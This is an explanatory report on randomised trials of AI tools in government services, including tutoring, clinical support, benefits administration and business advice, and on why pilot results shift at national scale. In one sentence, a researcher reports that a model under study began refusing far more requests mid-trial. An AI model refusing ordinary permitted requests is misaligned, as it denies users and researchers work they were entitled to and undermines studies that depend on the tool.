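In late 2025 Google DeepMind and Fab AI, which works on technology for children who are learning least, tested Google's Gemini in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which covered 48 maths classes and 1,763 pupils. Within each school and grade, a lottery picked half the classes to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Gemini, while the rest had their usual lessons.

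Classes assigned to Gemini used it in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the aim of each lesson and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class discussed what they had learned. Teachers of control classes had attended the same day of training, so the training alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Google was testing its own product, but Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

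Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations (SD) higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

Google & Fab AI also report a gain of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed 12 hours. This is roughly the 0.26 SD figure divided by the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours, which assumes that pupils with less time gained nothing. But a pupil who did ten hours probably learned something. Their separate estimate of 0.016 SD per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 SD from 12 hours. The 0.26 figure is the better one for a ministry to plan with because it doesn't depend on how the benefit builds up over the hours.

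Pupils who started with higher maths scores gained more. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) larger for each SD by which a pupil's starting score exceeded the average. On that pattern, a pupil who started one SD above average gained roughly 0.45 SD, and a pupil who started one SD below gained roughly 0.06 SD. Google & Fab AI suspect that poorer motivation, reading and digital skills held the weaker pupils back.

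The schools probably had more help than a national program would give them. EducAid, a charity that ran the trial locally, stationed a monitor at each school to charge devices and fix technical problems. The classes also gained tablets or computers and a new lesson structure, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from Gemini itself. CGD notes that it is unclear whether the program was cheap to run.

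Pupils in the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. The result is therefore an average over two models, and a ministry would get neither of them today.

### After-school English in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school program that a World Bank team ran in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Pupils aged about 15 practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs, and a teacher supplied the first prompt and kept them on task. About half of the eligible pupils applied, and a lottery gave places to 657 of the 1,328 applicants. The rest had only their normal school day.

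The study's summary leads with a gain of 0.31 SD on a test that covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. Pupils who had spent six weeks with a chatbot would naturally know more about AI than those who had not. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. Lottery winners also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. This result is more convincing because the researchers did not design that exam around the program. For comparison, De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median effect on test scores was 0.10 SD.

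Only about 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the researchers' final test. The trial understates the gain if the extra test-takers among the winners were mostly weaker pupils, and overstates it if they were mostly stronger ones. The researchers therefore calculated Lee bounds, which remove the surplus test-takers from the group with better attendance. This meant dropping about 92 of the 422 winners who took the test, removing the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest in the other. The effect was positive and significant in both. This check is demanding, but it assumes that winning a place did not put anyone off taking the test.

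The result also depends heavily on one large school. Without that school, the effect on the full test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, and the evidence becomes much weaker. San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a World Bank review also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, re-ran the analysis and reproduced every table and chart. That rules out calculation errors but doesn't show how the missing pupils would have scored.

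The Benin City trial is less informative about the chatbot's effect than the one in Sierra Leone, where Gemini replaced part of the ordinary lessons. In Benin City, students selected for the program could get up to 18 hours of supervised English practice, while those not selected got none. Eighteen extra hours with a teacher and a textbook might also have raised scores. A third group taught that way would have shown how much the chatbot added.

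De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling and calculate that the program produced 3.2 such years per $100 spent. These figures imply a cost of about $47 to $63 per pupil. The gain sounds large in years because pupils in many poor countries learn little in a school year. On this conversion, a year of ordinary schooling is worth only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD.

The team also predicts that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. This assumes each session would add as much as in the pilot. Nobody has tested the prediction, and pupils' interest could fade well before the end of a year. As in Sierra Leone, pupils with better earlier marks gained more, and so did those from better-off homes.

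### A chatbot that raised practice scores and lowered exam scores

Neither of those programs left pupils alone with a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, who were divided at random into three groups for a series of maths sessions. In each session, pupils practised problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and simply answered their questions. Another had GPT Tutor, which had instructions intended to protect learning. The control group had only course notes and a textbook. The researchers provided both chatbots, which ran on GPT-4.

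| Compared with the control group | Practice grades, with the chatbot | Exam grades, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm avoided |

If control pupils averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, a 17% reduction would leave the GPT Base group at about 50. Bastani and colleagues explain that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" in practice and then did worse on their own.

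A ministry that looked only at practice results would have judged both chatbots successful, GPT Base moderately so. The practice results would also have misled it about GPT Tutor. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of the damage, but pupils who more than doubled their practice grades did not improve nearly as much in the exam.

In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and 2% gave direct solutions, according to Google's analysis, which used another Gemini model. This may help explain why pupils there learned more, but the two trials also differed in their pupils, lessons and models. No single trial has compared the two approaches in Sierra Leone's schools.

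AI can also help pupils by taking work off their teachers. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports that automated essay marking in Brazil gave teachers more time with students, whose scores on a standardised exam rose. In the United States, a chatbot for students about to start university increased on-time enrolment in one place, but only for some students in another.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but no clear gain for patients

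Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted two randomised studies of AI Consult, an assistant built into the clinics' patient record system. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in both studies. AI Consult checks what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can reject the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Half the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, had the AI tool. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which implies an error rate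 of roughly 35% without the tool and 29% with it.

The doctors judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those notes, so part of the improvement could be better record-keeping rather than better care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel of doctors and took part in the analysis.

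In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left only slightly fewer of them unresolved than clinicians who could not. Penda then tracked each clinician's record, sent personal feedback and appointed colleagues as coaches, and the clinicians began to act on more warnings. A health ministry that bought the tool without taking these steps could get a smaller effect.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was patients' health, measured by counting treatment failures within 14 days, such as deaths and symptoms that had not cleared up.

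| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

Slightly more patients in the AI group than in the control group had a treatment failure, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably reversed because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. Michigan Public (2026), a radio network, reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not significant. Readers can't tell from this that the unadjusted difference went the other way. The trial doesn't establish either a benefit or a harm.

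The trial's size was the main obstacle. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 patients. By the sample-size formula above, and ignoring clustering, that would be enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.8%. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

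Clinicians' work improved again, with reviewers more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever got antibiotics correctly, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure. Reviewers examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

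The model cost about 4 cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, so the tool might pay for itself. But Agweyu and colleagues did not plan that analysis in advance, and the 4 cents excludes training, support and the patient record system.

Public clinics might gain more or less from AI Consult than Penda did. Penda already had automatic reminders based on fixed rules. After it introduced them alongside other improvements, compliance with national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. Clinics with lower standards have more errors to prevent, but many lack the electronic records that AI Consult needs.

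Giving AI directly to patients has produced mixed results. In Kenya, pregnant women who got informational messages and an AI-supported helpdesk knew more, prepared better for birth and received better care afterwards, according to J-PAL. Because the women got both services, the result can't be credited to the AI alone. In a trial led by the University of Oxford, which used ten medical scenarios written with doctors, people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as a web search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

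### Unemployment claims in Colorado

Colorado's labour department worked with Stanford University to test AI with its own staff. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send them questions before deciding whether the worker can get unemployment benefits. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool the researchers built, which suggests topics and drafts the questions. For privacy, they used a small open model, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which could run on the department's own secure system. They trained it further on 46,000 examples from past claims.

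Eight officials alternated between weeks with and without the tool, and a lottery decided which came first for each official. They worked on old claims, so no claimant's benefits depended on the results. Six of the department's quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts without knowing whether the officials had used the tool to write them.

All eight officials called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of 4 seconds per set of questions, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). The tool produced drafts instantly, and the officials spent the time they gained editing them. The reviewers had no clear preference for the AI-assisted drafts (p = 0.37). Those drafts contained more questions, an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8 without the tool, which could mean more work for claimants.

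The trial also shows how a comparison with past performance can mislead. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. With only 90 comparisons, this is weak evidence (p = 0.1), but a software vendor could have presented it as proof of improvement. Yet reviewers also preferred the questions that officials in the trial wrote without AI, by 56% to 26% over the originals. Those officials may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew someone would check.

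Two officials said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with AI, and the tool seemed to bring their work up to their colleagues' standard. AI could therefore be more useful to weaker or newer staff, but testing this would take a larger trial, since the result comes from only two people.

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the award-winning project, refers to "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions in Colorado" in *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*. The trial did not show this, because it didn't measure how long decisions took. The tool also made no clear difference to the time officials spent drafting questions. The foundation's broader advice, to test a tool and use the evidence to decide whether to expand it, is sound. Testing a stronger model before giving up on the idea would also be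 fair, since LLaMA-3 8B was small even when the team chose it.

### Tax fraud, labour courts and procurement

Even when a tool makes better predictions, an agency still has to act on them. A machine-learning tool in India was better than older methods at spotting tax fraud, but the amount of tax collected did not rise. J-PAL attributes this partly to institutional procedures that made the tool's advice hard to follow up.

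Like the tuberculosis clinic with too few nurses, a tax office may gain little from better predictions if it lacks the staff to act on them. If its lawyers can pursue only 15 cases a year, finding 40 fraudulent firms instead of 20 brings in little or no extra money. Wisconsin's accurate dropout predictions may have had limited value for a similar reason.

Two studies in other public services show that results can depend on who sees the AI's output. In Mexico, officials gave parties to labour disputes information about conciliation and a machine-learning prediction of how their case would end. More cases settled immediately when workers received this information in person, and the courts' caseload fell. In Chile, monthly AI-assisted reports on procurement officers' performance improved efficiency, but only when managers could see them too. Each study tested a package that included more than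 a prediction, so neither can show that AI was essential.

### Business advice in Kenya

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month experiment that randomly selected which of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs got a business assistant running on GPT-4. No government was involved in running the service.

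The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%. If each group made up half the sample, the average would be a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero when small firms' profits vary so much.

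Regression to the mean can't explain the pattern, because it affects the control group too. The difference between the two groups' effects, more than 0.20 SD, is also better supported than the separate estimate for each group.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which suggestions they followed. A developer who read every conversation and checked the quality of every answer would probably have missed the harm, and an official who looked only at the average would have missed it too.

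A government that offers a business chatbot to its poorest traders could leave them worse off on average, even if the same chatbot helps established firms. Having a human adviser help people choose among the chatbot's suggestions might prevent this, but this experiment didn't test that.

### How early signs compare with final results

The table compares the signs an agency could have seen early, such as use, satisfaction and accuracy, with the outcome that mattered most. It covers the most detailed of the trials above and the Indian tax tool.

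| Service | Model | Who ran it | Early sign | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths lessons, Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Charity, in government-supported schools | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours of use | Test scores up 0.26 SD |
| After-school English, Nigeria | Copilot (GPT-4) | World Bank team, in public schools | 72% average attendance | English up 0.24 SD, school exam up 0.21 SD |
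| GPT Base, Turkey | GPT-4 | Researchers | Practice grades up 48% | Exam grades down 17% |
| GPT Tutor, Turkey | GPT-4 | Researchers | Practice grades up 127% | Most of the harm avoided, no comparable exam gain |
| Clinical assistant, Kenya | GPT-4o | Private clinics | Fewer errors in notes | No clear change in patients' health |
| Unemployment claims, Colorado | LLaMA-3 8B | State agency, on old claims | All 8 users called it useful | No clear change in time or quality |
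| Tax fraud detection, India | Machine-learning tool | Tax system | More accurate flags | No rise in tax collected |
| Business advice, Kenya | GPT-4 | Researchers | Similar advice for strong and weak firms | No clear average effect, weaker firms about 10% worse |

People's outcomes clearly improved in only two of the eight rows, and got worse in one. These results are too few and too varied to estimate how often AI services succeed, but they do show that heavy use, happy users and accurate output don't reliably predict whether outcomes will improve. Similarly, the software developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

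The results differ partly because some outcomes are easier to measure. Every pupil gets a test score, so a trial with about a thousand pupils can detect a moderate improvement. Improvements are harder to detect in Penda's clinics, where only 2% of patients had a treatment failure, and in small firms, whose profits vary a lot from month to month. The clinics could therefore have had a worthwhile benefit even though the trial found no clear change. A benefit seems less likely in Colorado, where the time saved was close to zero and the officials already had good drafts to work with.

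When a service showed no benefit, the problem often arose after the AI had produced its output. Pupils in Turkey relied on the chatbot's answers, officials in Colorado had to edit the drafts, and India's tax agency struggled to use the warnings. A better model could reduce the editing in Colorado, but it could make the problem in Turkey worse, because a chatbot that answers more questions correctly gives pupils less reason to work anything out. In India, a better model would probably change little until the agency could act on more of the warnings.

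Among pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria and entrepreneurs in Kenya, those who started ahead tended to gain more. This may be because people need some knowledge to ask a useful question or recognise bad advice. Colorado's two weaker officials seem to be an exception, perhaps because they were trained staff doing a narrow task, but that evidence is thin. An agency that wants to help people who are behind should therefore define that group before the trial and report effects for it separately.

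None of these trials tested a chatbot or assistant that a government was already running nationwide. The models tested are also old by the standards of December 2026. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so the results are a poor guide to the exact effect a government would get now. The reasons for the disappointing results will probably stay relevant for longer than the measured effects.

More results are expected. J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good* reports that the first funding round of its program, with money from Google.org, supported four randomised trials and four pilots across seven countries. In Tamil Nadu, health workers will use a handheld device and a machine-learning prediction to look for people at risk of silent heart attacks, and researchers will measure whether more people get a diagnosis and whether they follow it up. A study in France will test whether AI recommendations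 help the public employment service match jobseekers to vacancies faster and better. Both studies examine government services and measure more than the AI's accuracy.

Education trials are also starting to compare several versions of a tool. Eedi, a British maths-learning company, and Google DeepMind have begun a four-arm trial of an AI tutor with 1,525 pupils at 10 secondary schools, according to Eedi's *Launched*. The trial will last 12 weeks, only four weeks longer than the lessons in Sierra Leone, so it will not show whether pupils keep any gains for a year or more.

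## Why pilot results change at national scale

The Sierra Leone maths trial had a technical monitor in each of its 12 schools. Repeating it exactly in 20,000 schools would take 20,000 monitors, and a government would probably do without them. Pupils would then get a different program and perhaps a different result. Most of the evidence on how results change with scale comes from programs without AI, but the reasons apply to AI services too.

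### Pilot sites and pilot users

Pilots tend to start where staff want them. In the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot pilot, volunteers were about twice as likely as randomly chosen staff to return a usable diary. People who do so probably also put more effort into learning the tool. The team behind a pilot may also be unusual. The Center for Global Development suggests that results could vary more between good and bad teams delivering the same AI service than between different AI services.

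A pilot's users may also differ from the national population. For example, a pilot of an AI tutor might recruit mostly good schools. A ministry can correct for some of this by reweighting, which means weighting the effect on each group in the pilot by that group's share of the national population.

| Pupils' starting level | Effect in the pilot | Share of pilot pupils | Share of pupils nationally |
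|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.40 SD | 50% | 20% |
| Average | 0.20 SD | 30% | 30% |
| Weak | 0.05 SD | 20% | 50% |

The average effect in the pilot is 0.27 SD. The predicted national effect is:

(0.20 × 0.40) + (0.30 × 0.20) + (0.50 × 0.05) = 0.165 SD

A ministry that quoted the pilot's average would overstate the national gain by more than 60%, even if the tutor helped each kind of pupil as much across the country as it did in the pilot.

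Reweighting makes the estimate less certain, because half the weight goes to the group with the fewest pilot pupils. If the pilot had 1,000 pupils, half of them in a control group, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.15 to 0.39 SD for the pilot average and from 0.01 to 0.32 SD for the national figure. A pilot of the same size with the national mix of pupils would have narrowed the national interval by about a fifth.

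The method also requires that the pilot include pupils of every kind. If a fifth of the country's pupils attend schools without reliable electricity, and the pilot had no such schools, it provides no measured effect to apply to them. Assuming that they gain nothing would lower the prediction to about 0.13 SD. And if the pilot's weak pupils had unusually keen teachers, 0.05 SD is too high for weak pupils elsewhere.

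### Kenya's contract teachers

Reweighting can't correct for a change in who runs the program. A trial in Kenya tested the effect of such a change. In 2009 the government announced that it would fund schools to hire teachers on short contracts, which cost much less than civil service posts and gave teachers a reason to perform well. Earlier trials, including one run by a nonprofit in western Kenya, had found that contract teachers raised test scores.

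*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which ran in 192 government primary schools from June 2010 to October 2011. By random draw, 64 schools got a contract teacher through the education ministry, 64 got one through the charity World Vision, and 64 got no extra teacher. The ministry and the charity offered the same contracts.

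| | World Vision | Education ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on test scores, adjusted for earlier scores | 0.18 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Effect on test scores, unadjusted | 0.15 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Months with a contract teacher in post, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Average delay in paying salaries | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers present when observers came | 73% | 63% |
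| Teachers who thought the union represented their interests | 15% | 38% |

J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that the government's version had no impact on test scores. The evidence is less firm than that because it depends on an adjustment for pupils' earlier scores. Pupils in the ministry's schools had, apparently by chance, scored 0.14 SD above the control group before the program began, so the program did not cause all of their later lead. The adjustment is reasonable, and Bold and colleagues checked that nobody had tampered with the random assignment. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two versions runs from about −0.02 to 0.35 SD. A second method of adjustment gives a gap of 0.20 SD, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

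The ministry provided less supervision and paid teachers later. Later pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores, and if that relationship holds, one extra month of delay would account for about a third of the gap. The ministry's teachers were also more often friends or relatives of existing staff or school committee members, but this had no clear link to results.

The larger problem seems to have been political. In October 2010, a year before the trial's final tests, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The deal didn't cover teachers in the trial, but those who worked for the ministry may have expected the same treatment, which would have removed the incentive created by a short contract. In the ministry's schools, the effect on test scores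 was 0.29 SD lower where the teacher or school had contact with the union. World Vision's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to the political reaction, but they treat this as suggestive because contact with the union wasn't randomly assigned.

In the trial, some school committees, which include parents, also received training in how to oversee the new teacher. The national program left out this useful training. The ministry's best result, a gain of 0.53 SD, came from schools that combined the training with higher pay and central hiring. The combination closest to the national program had the same pay and hiring but no training, and its estimated effect was −0.25 SD, which could easily be due to chance. Each combination had only four schools, so these figures are rough. The ministry hired 18,000 teachers before it had even these results, and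 Bold and colleagues had no data on what those teachers achieved.

The trial's schools had larger classes and lower exam results than the average Kenyan primary school. Earlier versions of the paper found bigger gains where pupils started further behind, so an average school would probably have gained less than 0.18 SD even with World Vision running the program.

### When everybody gets the service

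A union has little reason to fight a pilot with 128 teachers, and a small program also has little effect on market prices. Suppose an AI forecast raises a farmer's harvest by 10%. In a pilot with 1,000 farmers, the crop's price stays the same, so she earns 10% more. If most farmers in the region harvest 10% more and the price falls by 8%, she earns only about 1% more (1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012). The forecast may still be worth its cost because families who buy the crop pay less, but much of the benefit then goes to them instead of to farmers.

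An evaluator who compared farmers within that region would miss this. A farmer who ignored the forecast now earns 8% less than before, so users still earn 10% more than non-users. To measure the change in price, the evaluator would have to randomise whole markets.

Staff and equipment can run short in the same way. Using an AI screening tool in one district might add 300 samples a month at a state laboratory with spare capacity for 2,000. If 20 districts adopt the tool, they add 6,000, and most patients wait for results that came promptly in the pilot. Hiring also gets harder. In the Kenyan trial, offering $121 a month instead of $67 made schools about 12 percentage points more likely to have a teacher in post. A national program that needs thousands of recruits may have to pay more than the pilot did or leave posts empty, particularly in remote areas.

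Scale can also reduce the cost per user. Software that costs £2 million to build works out at £200 each for 10,000 users and £2 each for a million.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Published pilots can also be a poor guide because successful ones are more likely to reach a journal. There is unusually good evidence of this for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, without a ban or a large financial incentive. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with trials by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The units kept records of every trial, whether or not it worked. The table combines the published averages with details from the paper's 2020 working version.

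| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up from 17.2% by 1.4 points, and researchers test it with 484 people in each group. By the usual standard, only an estimate of about 4.8 points or more would be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, every positive effect they report will be more than three times the true effect. With 10,006 people in each group, an estimate of about 1 point would be significant, so the published figures would be much closer to the truth.

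Most of the remaining difference comes from how the nudges were designed and delivered. Academic researchers more often approached people in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. Staff at the units also reported stricter institutional constraints and said the nudges they tested were further from their ideal design. The units did not repeat the nudges studied in the journals, so the comparison can't show how much less effective any single nudge would be at scale.

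An increase of 1.4 points is still useful, because changing a letter costs almost nothing. If a ministry sent the letter to a million people, 14,000 more of them would act. But a ministry that had planned using the journals' average would have expected 87,000. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the units' results, the median guess was 4 points. People who worked on nudges for a living guessed just under 2.

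AI pilots can be distorted in the same way, especially when they involve a few hundred people. CGD proposes a public register of pilots that went no further, with prizes for researchers who report them.

### School ratings in Madhya Pradesh

Officials sometimes expand a program that had no effect in the first place. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, whose official test scores proved unreliable, also tried to improve how its schools were managed. Muralidharan and Singh (2020) evaluated this program in 1,774 randomly selected schools in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale*. Each school got a thorough assessment, a detailed rating and its own improvement plan, all considered good practice internationally. The program added no new consequences for staff if a school failed to improve.

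Nearly every school completed its assessment, and the ratings were informative about school quality. Yet the trial found no effect on how the schools functioned or on what pupils learned. The government still expanded the program widely.

This lack of effect should have carried more weight than a success in a small pilot. The program was large and covered randomly chosen schools, so an unusual group of sites can't explain the result. Yet a progress report on completed assessments would have looked excellent. An AI system that wrote an improvement plan for every school in a day could produce the same record faster, but the plans would still have no effect if nobody had a reason to carry them out.

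### When the model changes

An AI service may change between the pilot and the national program, whereas a contract teacher or a reminder letter stays much the same. Across 741 AI trials in the American Economic Association's registry, the average planned length is 11.3 months, according to the Center for Global Development. Leading AI companies typically release more than three generations of their main models in that time, and writing up and publishing the trial results takes longer still.

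Governments also took part in a smaller share of the registry's AI-related trials (10.7%) than of all its trials (14.1%). Counting every unclear entry as a government trial gives a similar gap, 11.6% against 15.9%. Most AI trials therefore can't show the kind of difference that appeared between World Vision and Kenya's education ministry.

The model can even change during a trial. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had studied or were studying how language models affect people's performance, mostly in fields such as biosecurity and software rather than public services. One researcher noticed that the same model had begun refusing far more requests, and could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone in the program group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes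 a mixture of versions. If it reaches some people before others, the researchers can no longer say which tool they tested.

Users change too. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of learning to use it. A result can even reverse. METR found that AI slowed software developers down, but when it repeated the study with newer tools, AI seemed to speed them up.

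### Whether results expire with the model

Hanney, who also co-wrote the Center for Global Development's analysis, expects hundreds of current trials to teach a useful but very specific lesson about a tool that is already out of date. He warns in *There is no randomising a technological revolution* that such a lesson could be "completely irrelevant by the time the paper ends up being published". He still wants researchers to run these trials, but he thinks economists should spend more effort on questions that trials can't answer, such as which jobs poorer countries might lose to AI, and use scenarios and economic models for those.

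The other response is that a trial also measures how people behave, which may change more slowly than the software. A trial can record whether staff open a tool, whether they trust its advice, and what they do next. In Penda's Nairobi clinics, for example, clinicians began to act on more of the AI's warnings only after coaching and feedback. A manager could use that finding with a newer model. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* defends trials more broadly, as a way to learn whether a service affects people's lives, what that effect costs, and whether the service does unexpected harm.

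Suppose health workers open an AI tool for 40% of patients, follow its advice half the time, and get correct advice 80% of the time. Correct advice then guides the care of 16% of patients (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8). A new model that is right 95% of the time would raise this to 19%, while getting staff to open the old tool for 60% of patients would raise it to 24%. A ministry that knows all three rates, and not just the trial's final result, can make a reasonable first guess about the new model without running another trial, and can see that low use is the bigger obstacle.

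Using a pilot's results to estimate the effect of a newer model would still be a guess, because the rates measured in the pilot affect one another. Staff may consult a better model more often, or they may stop checking its answers. The measured size of an effect therefore goes out of date fairly quickly, but the reasons for it stay useful longer if the evaluators recorded them. A report that gives only an average effect and the name of a discontinued model is of little use a year later.

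### Testing the version a government would run

The Kenyan trial was informative because it tested the ministry's version as well as the charity's. The Center for Global Development recommends adding an arm to AI trials to test a version that a government could run everywhere, which would serve the same purpose.

Including a cheaper version as a trial arm can change which version a government chooses, as well as the forecast. Suppose the best version of an AI tutor costs $60 a pupil, including a trained helper, and raises scores by 0.25 SD. A version with a cheaper model and no helper costs $8 a pupil and raises them by 0.10 SD. With $8 million, a ministry could give the best version to about 133,000 pupils or the cheaper one to a million. The cheaper version would produce three times as much learning in total. Detecting the difference between their effects would take about 700 pupils per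 arm, before adjusting for pupils who share a school.

### Re-testing after the model changes

IDinsight suggests starting with a full trial once the product is stable, then checking each new version with an A/B test. The A/B test randomly gives some users the current version (A) and others the new one (B), so nobody goes without the service. If the gain was 0.20 standard deviations (SD) in the first trial and two later upgrades added 0.03 and 0.02, the total would be roughly 0.25 SD.

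That sum assumes that outcomes without the service have stayed the same. If pupils outside the program have started using free chatbots that raise their scores by 0.10 SD, the tutor now adds only 0.15 SD. An A/B test can't detect this, because everyone in it has the tutor. IDinsight therefore recommends a new trial, with a control group that doesn't get the service, when the users, the product or the alternatives have changed substantially.

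Some outcomes take too long to measure after every update. An agency can instead use an early sign, such as the kinds of questions users ask, but only if the original trial showed that the sign predicts the final outcome. In the Turkish maths trial, practice grades would have been a misleading sign because they rose while exam grades fell.

An A/B test also needs both versions to be available at once, and a supplier may withdraw the old model. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that AI companies guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. A government could write an overlap period into its contract, then move a randomly chosen half of its offices to the new model a few months before the rest.

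### A small permanent comparison group

Keeping a small group without the AI service would show whether the service still helps after the model, staff and public habits have changed several times. Suppose a service has a million users a year, and the agency randomly selects 2% of them, or 20,000 people, to go without it. If 7% of people have a bad outcome without the service, and the service lowers that to about 6.5%, a yearly comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would cost little to run with administrative data on the outcome.

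The agency can often withhold the AI while still providing the service. Patients on India's telemedicine platform would still see a doctor, but the doctor would not get the AI's suggested diagnoses. Since doctors may remember what they learned from the software, it would be better to choose doctors at random than patients, though this would require a larger group.

If the AI prevents 5 bad outcomes per 1,000 people a year, withholding it from a comparison group of 20,000 people for a year would allow about 100 bad outcomes that it could have prevented. An agency could reduce that number by shrinking the group once several years of results agree. It could also draw a new group every year so that nobody waits long, but then it couldn't measure benefits that take longer than a year to appear.

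## What governments and AI developers now require

None of the main government rules described here requires a small comparison group, which would show an agency whether its AI service still helps. Several require an "impact assessment", which is usually a document that officials complete before they use a system, setting out what could go wrong and who could be harmed. This differs from an impact evaluation, which measures what the system changed once people were using it.

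Australia's new rules require agencies to assess their use of AI against national ethics principles such as fairness, safety and privacy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026). The first requirement began on 15 June 2026 and the rest take effect in December. An agency could pass such an assessment with a tool that isn't useful to anyone.

The table compares five rules from Britain, the United States and the European Union.

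| Rule | Who must act | When | Evidence it asks for | If ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
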